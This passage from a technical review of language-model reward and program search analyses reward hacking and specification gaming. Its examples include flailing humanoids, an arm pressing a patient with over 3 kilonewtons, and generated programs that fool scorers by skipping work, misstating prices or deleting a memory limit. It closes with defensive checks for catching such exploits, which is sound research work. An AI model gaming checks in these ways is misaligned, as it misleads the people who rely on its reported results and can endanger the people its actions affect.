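| HumanoidBench | Reference reward | Mean forward speed, up to 1 metre per second | Reference reward |

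Outside Meta-World, F was the total of the benchmark's hand-written reward, although the language model never saw that reward's code. Two other methods ranked candidates by a model's rating of video frames, and CARD did not rank them at all.

The rated clips came from a mixture of these methods, and the study does not break down its published ratings by ranking signal, so an odd gait in the sample may come from a search that never used the reference reward. The study can show which behaviours a score fails to penalize, but not how much ranking by that score increased their frequency.

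### A humanoid's gait and a patient's arm

HumanoidBench's walking reward multiplies terms for standing upright, moving at close to 1 metre per second and using little effort. None of these terms describes how the legs should move. The human study scored each clip by dividing its total reward by 700, HumanoidBench's threshold for success. Of the 67 learned policies, nine scored above 75%. These nine flailed their way forward, and the raters judged all of them unnatural.

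Low-scoring policies looked no more natural. Across all the HumanoidBench clips, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were at the bottom of the scale. Many low scorers may have looked unnatural because they fell over, but the sample contained almost no natural gaits at any score, so reranking these policies would have achieved little. A metric that included gait could still have helped guide the revisions by giving the model feedback that its rewards were producing flailing.

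A more alarming case comes from Assistax, where a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that, by an international standard for robots that work alongside people, this is enough force to cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

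The reference reward, used to rank candidates in Eureka and similar methods, includes contact-force terms. But it adds up rewards over 1,000 steps, so good steps can outweigh a brief, violent one. The reported score has the same weakness because it is the share of steps on which the tool is in place and the force condition holds. One step at 3 kilonewtons lowers it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Neither score singles out the worst moment, which a patient would care about.

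### Whether to blame the metric or the search

One could object that these are faults in the benchmarks and that the searches did what their designers asked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives good evidence for this. It describes two policies written by hand, without reward search or learning. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, but both earned about as much reference reward as the best learned policies, so the formula for the reference reward was flawed before any search began.

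The two scripts also show how much depends on the exact metric. Rocking in place earns the reference reward but should score close to zero on mean forward speed, the number reported when comparing methods. Hopping backwards at the right speed should do well on both, so adding mean forward speed as a second check would expose only the rocking.

The error is in the metric, as the objection says, and fixing the metric is the right repair. Automation makes that repair more urgent, because a flawed metric does little harm until something selects for high scores on it. An engineer who writes a reward by hand and sees the robot hop backwards will change the reward. An automated search that trains 40 policies doesn't need anyone to watch them, so a hopping policy can become the basis for the next round.

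BIRD's developers hypothesize that stronger search methods will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They reason that task descriptions usually specify the goal but leave out most of how to achieve it, and that language models optimize aggressively for rewards.

This could mean that scores will improve faster than behaviour, or that behaviour will get worse. The weaker claim is regressional Goodhart again, which applies to any inexact metric. The stronger claim holds only if unnatural behaviour helps the score, as it might if flailing is the easiest way for a simulated humanoid to reach 1 metre per second.

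In the human study, more natural policies tended to score higher. This is evidence against the stronger claim, but it isn't conclusive, because the correlation includes many policies that failed and could be different among those that succeeded. It would be easy to test the claim directly by filming the winner of every iteration, having people rate the clips for naturalness without knowing their order, and checking whether naturalness falls as F rises.

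### Success or a graded score

Eureka's experiments used both kinds of metric. F was a yes-or-no success test on the 20 two-handed tasks, and its form varied by task on the other nine. Ma and colleagues warn that F "may not fully align with human intent".

With a success test, a policy can't build up a high score from partial credit. The test also makes the reward-versus-success alarm possible. Wang and colleagues had to turn that alarm off for simulated runners, because the runners are supposed to go fast and have no point at which they have succeeded, so checks based on success misfired. Feedback based on the trend in reward removed one cause of false alarms but did not make the runners reliably better.

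Experiments also support ranking by success. BIRD's developers switched 30 design choices on and off in three search methods, over nine tasks with five seeds each. Only four choices clearly helped, including using task success as the fitness. But they measured the benefit by benchmark score, which on six of the nine tasks is the success flag itself, so much of the finding is that ranking by a number raises that number. The finding is still useful to someone who wants a high success rate and is tempted to rank by a shaped reward because it is smoother, but it isn't evidence that the resulting policies behave more naturally.

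A success test also has to specify when the policy must succeed. Meta-World counts an episode as a success if the success flag is on for at least one step, so a policy that pushed an object through the target and off the table could pass. Requiring the object to stay at the target for, say, two seconds would rule this out.

If no candidate ever succeeds, all the success rates are zero and the search cannot rank them. Success rates are also noisy when there are few test episodes. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.16 over ten episodes and 0.07 over fifty. This noise adds to the variation between training runs, and both contribute to the winner's curse.

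A graded score can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, which matters most in the early rounds of a hard task. But its parts have to be weighted against each other, and a policy may find an easy way to earn one of them. Examples include HumanoidBench's reward and the standard score under which AutoRL produced a humanoid that jumped and fell.

A reasonable compromise is to rank candidates by success rate and use the graded score only to break ties. The graded score then guides selection when every candidate fails, but it can't lift a candidate above one that succeeds more often. With few test episodes, differences in success rate small enough to be noise should also count as ties.

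### Limits on unsafe behaviour

A designer who worries about force, speed or falls can address them in the prompt, in R or in F. DrEureka, an extension of Eureka for transferring policies to real robots, adds an instruction to the prompt asking for stable, smooth motion. This changes what the language model writes, but selection can undo the effect. If F doesn't measure smoothness and a jerky policy scores slightly higher than a smooth one, selection favors the jerky policy.

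A penalty in R affects training, but if it is too large, the policy can learn to avoid the task altogether. A penalty in F affects the ranking, but an unsafe policy can offset it with large enough gains on other terms. The scratching policy illustrates the danger of leaving force as one term in a total.

With a limit, the search instead discards any candidate whose policy exceeds a set force at any step of any test episode, then ranks the rest by success. A limit far below 3 kilonewtons would rule out the scratching policy no matter how well it scratched. If every early candidate breaks the limit, the search can rank them by how far they exceed it until some pass.

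Rare violations are hard to catch this way. A policy that breaks the limit in one episode in 100 will pass a 20-episode test 82% of the time (0.99^20). As a rule of thumb, if n episodes contain no violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean episodes. Running that many for every candidate may take too much compute, but it is usually feasible for the winner.

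If pressing harder raises the score, selection also pushes the force towards the limit. The limit should therefore be well below the force that causes injury. The simulator also has to measure the force correctly, which depends on the scoring code.

### Cheap tests before full training

A full training run for every candidate takes a lot of compute, so some searches start with a metric that needs less. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this in three stages for robots that navigate through crowds.

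1. No policy trains at all. The search has a store of 100 scenes with ten recorded robot paths each. A simple rule puts reaching the goal above making progress, and making progress above colliding. Each candidate reward function gets a score for how closely its ordering of the paths matches the rule's. The language model revises a population of eight functions over ten generations.
2. Each of the eight trains a small policy for 8,000 steps. The model reads several measures of its behaviour and revises the code. This repeats for 16 rounds.
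3. Each function trains a full policy for 10 million steps, with revisions over three rounds.

All 128 short runs in the second stage use about a tenth as many steps as one full run. Zhao and colleagues put the cost of a search at $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD.

A metric that takes little compute is still a selection target, with its own gaps. In the first stage, a reward function can lose points only for misjudging the recorded paths. If it would teach a policy a trick that appears in none of those paths, ten generations of selection do nothing to remove it. The later stages may catch the trick, but only if it affects their metrics.

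The method also assumes that candidates that do well in a low-compute stage do well after full training. Zhao and colleagues say they assess this with rank correlations between stages, but the results they show are plots of the score distribution in each stage. The distributions look alike, which is weak evidence, because two stages could have identical distributions and still rank the candidates in opposite orders.

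Rewards taken after the second stage gave a success rate of 92.9%, almost the same as the 93.2% after the third. Full training mainly changed the kind of failure, with collisions falling from 5.9% to 4.5% and timeouts rising from 1.4% to 2.3%.

A quick test can also be too easy to pass to be useful. While developing their own search recipe, BIRD's developers checked before training whether each candidate reward scored a scripted expert higher than a random policy. The check rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and they dropped it.

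Telling success from a plausible failure is harder. Yang and colleagues recorded people remotely operating a real robot on three tasks, with 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each. They then paired successful attempts with failed ones and measured how often a reward function gave the successful attempt the higher average reward. Rewards that a language model wrote in one pass did so 54% of the time on average, barely better than chance, while rewards from their own method did so 96.5% of the time. This kind of test can at least separate candidate rewards, but they trained no policies on the real robot, so it doesn't show that the higher-scoring rewards would have trained better policies there.

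### Several metrics at once

The natural response to a single number that leaves too much out is to measure more. EvoNav's second and third stages record success rate, travel time, path length, how much of the time the robot intrudes on the space people are about to enter, and how close it comes to them. A language model then ranks the candidates using all of these measures, without a formula for combining them.

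The comparison below is with CrowdNav++, an existing navigation system that has the same policy architecture but a hand-designed reward. In the varied setting, the simulated people differ in size and speed and may change their destinations midway.

| | CrowdNav++, varied | EvoNav, varied | CrowdNav++, fixed | EvoNav, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 95.6% |
| Collision rate | 7.9% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
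| Intrusion time ratio | 4.18 | 7.71 | 3.06 | 8.89 |
| Average closest distance to a person | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

EvoNav's robot reaches its goal more often than CrowdNav++'s and hits fewer people. But it also spends nearly twice as much of its time in people's way in the varied setting, and nearly three times as much in the fixed one. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a crowd scene in which only CrowdNav++'s robot gets in people's way, though on average EvoNav's does so more.

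The language model saw metrics for both intrusion and distance, but little else in the process took them into account. The initial reward function had terms for progress, collisions and reaching the goal, but neither it nor the first-stage rule had a term for intrusion. Zhao and colleagues class both measures as secondary. The simulated people also never react to the robot, so cutting in front of someone has no consequence for the robot unless they collide. Rewards from Eureka and CARD led to similar levels of intrusion, 7.26 and 7.20 in the varied setting, so the problem isn't unique to EvoNav's ranking.

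Accepting more intrusion in exchange for fewer collisions may be reasonable, but nobody explicitly chose it. A weighted sum would have required the designer to state how many intrusions to accept for each collision avoided, and a limit, such as no more intrusion than the existing system, would have ruled this robot out. If the trade-off is left to a language model's overall impression, the designer doesn't have to decide, and it is hard to find out afterwards how much each counted.

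## Checking the scoring code before the search exploits it

HumanoidBench's speed score measures forward speed correctly but leaves out gait. Some scoring code doesn't measure what it is supposed to. For example, a throughput score may ignore unfinished work, or a success flag may turn on while the robot is still holding the object it was supposed to put down. Fixing an incomplete metric requires deciding what else matters, whereas fixing a faulty scorer means correcting a bug. The bug is also easier to detect, because separate code that measures the same quantity will give a different result.

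### Three transactions out of 300

The best measurements of selection under a faulty scorer come from program search, where the loop resembles Eureka's but the language model writes programs that do the task directly, with no policy to train. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) replayed 600 logged runs of 200 iterations each, covering five tasks and three search methods. They mainly compared the token use of search and independent sampling, but they also checked whether the winning programs did the task.

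One task was to order 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The best program from a method called AdaEvolve scored 5.06 times as high as the baseline, which was the best of a large pool of independently written programs. Its schedule finished early because it included only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it.

AdaEvolve's lead on this task came entirely from the exploit. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that placed every transaction, its ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02. The ratio for a second method, OpenEvolve, fell from 1.14 to 1.02. The ratio for the third, EvoX, stayed at 1.04 because all 40 of its winning programs had placed every transaction.

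| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 |
| Sending data between clouds | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Sending data between clouds | A false price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

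The two geometry scorers validate the output themselves, which explains why no run exploited them. The transaction exploit was the top-scoring result in only 2.5% of runs, but if every run had that chance of finding it, someone who did 40 runs and kept the best result would end up with the exploit 64% of the time.

The exploits also depended on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs instead of GPT-5 mini, all 118 winning programs on the transaction-scheduling task placed every transaction, but three winning programs on the cloud task still misstated their prices. A clean audit with one model therefore doesn't show that the scorer is safe to use with another.

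### How one exploit takes over a population

In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates scored at its level. This can happen because the search in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) keeps five separate populations, called islands, of up to five programs each, or 25 in total.

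1. An edit produces a program that skips most of the work, and the scorer gives it an inflated score.
2. The program goes to the top of its island. The search draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score, which in an island of five is a single program. The exploit is now the parent of about 70% of new programs there.
3. The language model edits this parent. Edits that leave the exploit alone keep the high score. An edit that restores the missing work makes the score collapse, so the repaired program looks like a failure.
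4. The island has room for only five programs, so the exploit's descendants push out the honest ones.
5. After every 50 programs, the search copies each island's best programs to its neighbours, and the process starts again there.

In Eureka, which keeps one winner per iteration, a single win is enough.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that lost a good result this way. The search generated programs that decide which entries to delete from the memory where a language model stores the text it has read. At iteration 1,073 it found a sound program that scored 90.7. At iteration 1,264 it found another that scored 95.6, the same as with no deletion. An edit had removed the code that limits how many entries to keep, so the program kept everything. The search then discarded the sound program, which remains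 only in the logs.

An exploit doesn't always ruin a search. Ishibashi and colleagues had models write programs to pack 26 circles into a square, where the best known sum of the radii is about 2.636. Without screening, some programs scored above 10 billion. But after the team discarded every score above 3, the best remaining score from the unscreened searches was 2.63599, as good as the best from the screened searches. The stronger of the two models produced exploits in about 8% to 17% of its programs, and the weaker one produced none. These figures are rough because each condition had only two runs, but they are a reason to recheck a scorer after upgrading the model.

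### What carries over to reward search

Exploits spread in reward search as they do in program search, because both copy from high scorers, but they reach the scorer less directly. A program can return a schedule with three transactions, whereas a reward function has to train a policy whose actions bring the simulator into a state that the scorer evaluates incorrectly. That state must be physically reachable, and the policy must learn to reach it within the training budget, and do so often enough to outscore candidates that don't exploit the scorer.

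Reachability also matters in language-model training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which a model trains directly on a scorer with a deliberate flaw. When the trigger for a false pass was "python", the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

In reward search, a flaw in F that gives false credit only some of the time may be enough to win the ranking, even though training isn't aimed at finding flaws. On a hard task where candidates that exploit no flaw succeed 30% of the time, a policy that gets false credit in half its episodes ranks first.

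Reward code could also raise the success score without the policy doing the task. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model asked to find attacks wrote programs that altered a game's live state, for instance by teleporting a player onto the apples it was supposed to collect. Generated reward code could do something similar if the simulator passes it the actual arrays of object positions instead of copies. Scoring each policy in a fresh process, with no generated code loaded, prevents this.

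### False successes in robot benchmarks

No one seems to have published an audit of a reward search comparable to IBM's. The closest evidence is about policies trained in other ways. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the success checkers of 142 simulated robot tasks from three benchmarks. They found 61 defects, of which 40 let incomplete attempts pass and 21 rejected valid ones.

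In one task, the robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The checker read the last command sent to the gripper, not the position of its fingers, so it reported success one physics step after the command to open, while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and scored existing policies with both versions. On a task called "click bell", the original checker accepted a contact that the simulator registers even when the objects are up to 2 cm apart. With the repaired checker, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, another's fell to zero, and a third kept all its successes.

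Across all the tasks tested, at most 9.1% of any policy's verdicts changed, and the policies' rankings stayed the same. That is reassuring for a leaderboard that averages over many tasks, but less so for a reward search, which usually optimizes one task at a time. On the bell task, if one policy scored 95% by hovering above the bell and another pressed it 90% of the time, a search would select the first. The policies in the study reached these states without a reward search selecting for them, so the study can't show how much more common selection would make them.

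Wrongly rejected attempts also mislead a search. In a task that asks the robot to move a stapler onto a pad, the original checker required a precise angle that the instructions didn't mention. One policy put the stapler on the pad in most episodes but got no credit. A reward search would have dropped the reward function used to train such a policy.

### Meta-World's one-step flag

Eureka and similar methods rank candidates on Meta-World by its success flag, so the flag is a natural place to look for exploits. *Meta-World* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, typically defines success by the distance between an object and its goal. An episode counts as a success if the flag is on for even one step, so in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, where episodes last 500 steps, the score reflects only the best step.

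Other researchers apply the flag differently. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) uses the one-step rule but notes that it is less restrictive than checking at the end of the episode. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) counts only the final step, to be closer to real use. *MemCorr-DP* (2026) notes that in tasks of opening and closing things, the one-step rule requires the handle to come within 8 cm of its target, but doesn't require the robot to be touching the handle or the handle to stay there.

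The rule probably matters little for a drawer, which tends to stay where the robot leaves it. It matters more for reaching, where the gripper can sweep through the target, and for pushing, where the object can slide past.

Human completion ratings closely match the flag, which suggests that the flag is generally sound. But the rated clips covered the whole range of scores, while an exploit would be concentrated among the highest scorers.

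Song and colleagues found 31 defects in a benchmark called RoboTwin 2.0. Only one involved a success that didn't last, but requiring success to hold for one second accounted for 50 of the 175 successes that the repaired checkers overturned. In one case, a phone tipped over within a second of the robot placing it on its stand.

Meta-World's one-step success rule is a suspected weakness, not a documented exploit, and testing it takes no extra training. If episodes continue after the first success, the same rollouts can show how often a policy succeeds on any step, on the final step, and for a full second without interruption. A candidate that scores 90% on the any-step measure but 30% on the one-second measure needs inspection. For ranking, the one-second measure is usually fairer than the final-step measure, which can fail a policy for drifting away long after it has finished the task.

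### Five checks, in order

Start with trivial and scripted policies, before training anything. An empty schedule would have exposed the transaction scorer in minutes. For a pushing task, a useful set would be:

| Test policy | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | Failure |
| Pushes the object to the target and leaves it there | Success |
| Stops just short of the target | Failure |
| Pushes the object through the target and off the table | Failure |
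| Reaches the target by an unusual route | Success |

Many benchmarks run only the second test, with a scripted expert. Near misses are more informative, as were the two scripted HumanoidBench policies that earned high reward without walking. Song and colleagues automated the search for such cases. One language model compared each task's instructions with its checker and staged the states where the two seemed to conflict. Another judged images of those states without access to the code. The model calls cost $0.78 per task. The visual review was needed because it rejected about two-thirds of the suspected defects.

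The next step is to re-run winners under independent code, because running the same scorer again can repeat its error. In IBM's cloud task, the simulator calculated costs from prices in the submitted plan, so a false price gave the same result on every run, and only a comparison with the real network exposed it. For a robot, independent code might determine success from logged object positions and contact forces instead of the benchmark's success flag. The check needn't cover every candidate. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it would have beaten the best verified score so far, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200. Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve, Google's program-search system, recommends validating winners on held-out data and suggests running each generated function twice on the same input to confirm that the output is identical.

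The third check is to record coverage, the share of the job that a candidate attempted, alongside the score. Examples are the share of transactions placed or requests answered. In a reward search, coverage could be the share of planned test episodes that ran to the end and returned valid numbers. A scorer that silently drops crashed episodes will overrate a policy that crashes the simulator whenever it is about to fail. Oved and colleagues point out that storing one coverage number per candidate would have made all their re-runs unnecessary.

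Researchers disagree somewhat about what to do with a candidate that fails this check. Poudel and colleagues mark it invalid and give it no score. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, recommend giving invalid programs a reduced score because they may contain good ideas. In one of their searches, a program that had timed out became the best of the run after a repair. A reduced score makes sense for a program that crashes or runs too long. But an exploit can have a score so inflated that it still wins after the penalty, and Google warns that a search may learn to ignore a constraint for this reason. Incomplete coverage should therefore disqualify a candidate.

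The fourth check, done during set-up, is to hide the scoring code from the generator and lock it. Google advises keeping this code in a separate file that the model can't see, rejecting programs that use functions such as "eval" or "exec", and verifying that code outside the editable section hasn't changed. Comments marking a section as off limits don't protect it. Poudel and colleagues' program had such comments, but the search software neither enforced them nor mentioned them in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits became more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files. In one case, the model deleted a memory limit and then caught the resulting error.

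Eureka gives the model the environment's source code with the reference reward removed, so a designer should check that the success test has been removed too. Hiding more of the source may do little harm, since including it in the prompt had no clear benefit in BIRD's tests of 30 design choices. The prompt still has to define success, but it can do so in words. Hiding the code prevents only deliberate exploits, and a policy can still find a flaw by chance in code the model was never shown.

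Finally, it helps to watch for sudden jumps in the score while the search is running. A score above a known limit is an obvious sign of an exploit, and so is one that exactly equals the result of skipping the task, as with the program that deleted nothing. Google suggests checking the evaluation time too, because a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer. An exploit found in the first round causes no later jump, so the first winner needs the same scrutiny. Ishibashi and colleagues have a separate model inspect each program before it can become a parent. In a reward search, watching the rollouts serves the same purpose.

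## Rewards fitted to one algorithm, setting or random seed

Even a scorer with no bugs tests a reward function only under the conditions used in the search, usually one learning algorithm, one group of settings and one environment. Many searches also train each candidate with a single random seed. The winning reward function may then produce poor policies with a different algorithm, longer training or another seed.

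### A definition of reward overfitting

In supervised learning, a model overfits if it beats a rival on the training examples but loses to it on new ones. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, carried this definition over to reward functions, with learning contexts in place of examples. Let D be all the contexts a designer cares about, D₁ the ones the designer has tried, and A_c the training procedure in context c. A reward function R₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward function R₂ such that

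E[ F( A_c(R₁) ) ] > E[ F( A_c(R₂) ) ], averaging over the contexts in D₁

E[ F( A_c(R₁) ) ] < E[ F( A_c(R₂) ) ], averaging over the contexts in D

R₁ performs better in the contexts tried but worse over the wider range, so the better choice depends on D. For someone who will only train with PPO at one group of settings, D is narrow, and R₁ may be a good choice.

### Rankings that change with the context

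To see how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues reused Singh and colleagues' grid of food and water. In their version, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward function is again four numbers, in the order [hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]. They excluded functions that obviously favour sitting at the water, leaving 5,196.

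The researchers trained ten agents per context on each reward function, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how much future reward each action should bring. They changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The score was the total number of steps during training on which the agent was fed. For deep learning algorithms, where one agent took 3 to 11 minutes to train, they used only 107 reward functions, all written by people.

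The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the rankings in two contexts. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

| Contexts compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
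| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |

A correlation of 0.07 is close to useless. Leaving ties aside, the two discount factors rank a random pair of the reward functions in the same order about 54% of the time. Even PPO and A2C, which are closely related algorithms, rank only about 63% of pairs in the same order.

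Noise probably explains some of this. An average over ten agents still depends partly on luck, which would lower the correlation even between two batches of runs in the same context. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because the published correlations all compare different contexts. The 107 functions were also all reasonable attempts at the task, which makes it easier for noise to change their order. But noise can't explain the largest reversals, because Booth and colleagues retrained those cases up to 1,000 times and the differences remained.

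### One reward at two discount factors

One of the largest reversals involved the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], which penalizes every step unless the agent is fed and not thirsty. Training lasted 2,000 episodes, or 400,000 steps. Agents were fed on about 94,000 of those steps (24%) with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 12,600 (3%) with 0.99.

One would expect the opposite, because food and water are 5 to 16 steps apart on this grid. A reward 16 steps away keeps 85% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 3% with 0.8.

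Booth and colleagues don't trace the cause, but it may be how large the penalties become when added up. A penalty of 1 at every step adds up to −1/(1 − 0.8) = −5 at the lower discount factor and −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100 at the higher one. If Q-learning's estimates start at zero, they also need about 20 times as many updates to settle at the higher discount factor. Until they do, an action can look good just because the agent has tried it less often, so its estimate has fallen less. These accidental differences could easily obscure the 1.1 points that separate a fed step from any other. The best reward function at 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], fits this explanation because its penalties add up to only −5.

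*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a discount factor of 0.99 when training on generated rewards with SAC and 0.8 when training with PPO. Moving a reward from the SAC setup to the PPO setup, or the reverse, would change both the algorithm and the discount factor.

The choice of algorithm can matter as much. With the reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents trained with DDQN were fed on an average of 232,055 steps over ten runs, while agents trained with A2C were fed on 107. Booth and colleagues picked this reward function because the difference was so extreme, then ran it another 30 times. The averages were then about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C, so the gap was real but only about half as large. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which a result selected for being extreme tends to overstate the true difference.

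### Thirty experts on the same grid

The paper also reports a study of 30 people who had used or studied reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students. Each had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the grid, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. They tried an average of 4.1 reward functions each, and 97% of participants shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the success metric itself.

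Afterwards, Booth and colleagues retrained each person's reward functions with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a person as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, a reward function the person had rejected beat their final choice by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Of the 22 people who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts of the grid, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored about 138,000 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored about 1,000.

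This test covers only half of the definition. It shows that the final choice did worse elsewhere, but not that it did better with the person's own algorithm and settings, which the test left out. Some of the 15 people may just have chosen badly. Giving each rejected function three chances to beat the final choice also raises the count.

A more basic problem was that 53% of all participants submitted reward functions that did not encode the task in every layout, so even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly in some layouts. For example, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] gives the agent 0.5 per step for staying at the water while hungry. Leaving to eat gives it 0.5 more per step, but it gets thirsty after ten steps on average, so a visit to the food gains about 5 points. While walking back thirsty, it then gets 0.55 less per step than if it had stayed at the water.

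| Distance from water to food (4 × 4 grid) | Chance of arriving before thirst | Gain from a successful visit | Cost of walking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps (nearest) | 73% | about 5 | 1.65 |
| 9 steps (farthest) | 39% | about 5 | 4.95 |

The trip is worthwhile when the food is three steps from the water. At nine steps, a successful trip barely breaks even and most attempts fail, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry. The person who wrote this reward function had warned against this mistake during the session. Unlike overfitting to an algorithm, the mistake is in the reward itself, so a better learner behaves worse. A search that tests candidates only in the three-step layout could select such a reward without revealing the problem.

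### Beyond one small grid

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one domain, where the true metric is known. Their score also sums performance over all of training, so it penalizes slow learning. Eureka scores a candidate by its best result during training, so two rewards that reach the same policy at different speeds would tie. Rankings in a Eureka-style search may therefore be more stable than these correlations suggest. However, the rewards in the study consist of four numbers, which leave little room for shaping, while generated code for a robot has many more terms that can fit a particular learner.

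There is some evidence that generated rewards transfer to other algorithms. In *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model wrote extra inputs for the policy together with a reward term, and the search used the TD3 algorithm. The best result also improved PPO and SAC without another search. Some of that improvement may come from the extra inputs. A candidate selected under one algorithm can also beat the baseline under another without being the best candidate for it, so this result is compatible with candidate rankings that hardly correlate between algorithms.

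General rules for writing rewards may transfer less well than they appear to. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, 2022) recommends penalizing each step instead of rewarding the goal. Its tests used Q-learning, and early results with a second algorithm suggested that the principles apply more widely. But the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], which follows the paper's advice closely, worked at only one of two discount factors.

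A reward can also be fitted to a particular length of training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, tested how the ranking of reward functions changes during training, on a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet. They copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward function and compared the results. While the policy was weak, the ranking was unstable or favoured a dense reward that gives coarse hints. Later, a different reward function ranked first and stayed there.

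Wu and colleagues then trained on the dense reward for a short warm-up before switching to a reward closer to the task. Over eight seeds, this raised peak success from 0.215 to 0.389 and success at the end of training from 0.022 to 0.163, compared with using the second reward throughout. So a search that saves compute with short training runs may favour rewards that suit the early stage of training. However, no single warm-up was best for every group of generated rewards.

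### When the whole search uses one seed

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) provide the clearest evidence about seeds in reward search in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. They compared Eureka with their own system, LEARN-Opt, which normally writes its own success metrics but can also use given ones. Each system ran ten searches per task. Each search trained eight candidates in each of five rounds, always on seed 42. The researchers then retrained each winner on seed 42 and on four seeds the search had not used.

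The table shows averages over the ten winners, with LEARN-Opt using given metrics. The shipped reward comes with the simulator and is scored on the four new seeds.

| Task and measure | Shipped reward | LEARN-Opt, seed 42 | LEARN-Opt, new seeds | Eureka, seed 42 | Eureka, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: average speed | 7.04 | 8.12 | 7.01 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| Humanoid: average speed | 5.79 | 5.33 | 4.53 | 4.14 | 3.99 |
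| Franka cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The rewards LEARN-Opt selected did worse on new seeds in all four tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot that has to run fast, they scored 15% higher than the shipped reward on seed 42, but the advantage disappeared on the new seeds. On the cabinet task, they went from matching the shipped reward's score to reaching less than half of it.

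Much of this drop is probably the winner's curse, and using the same seed for every candidate may add to it. A shared seed makes the comparison fairer in one way, because all candidates start from the same random network. But a reward function can happen to suit that network, and a revision of it may keep some of that advantage because the next round starts from the same network. Using a new seed for every run would prevent this. It is unclear how much of the advantage carries over in practice, since a small change to the reward can quickly send training down a different path.

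Eureka often showed the reverse. Its winners did better on the new seeds on Ant, on the cabinet task and on balancing a pole, where the average squared error fell from 0.0082 to 0.0050. The likely explanation differs by task:

- On Ant, the gain of 0.27 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 2.2 between searches, so it could easily be noise.
- On the cabinet task, Eureka's winners almost never opened the drawer on seed 42. A score that close to zero has little room to fall, and a search in which nearly every candidate fails has little luck to select.
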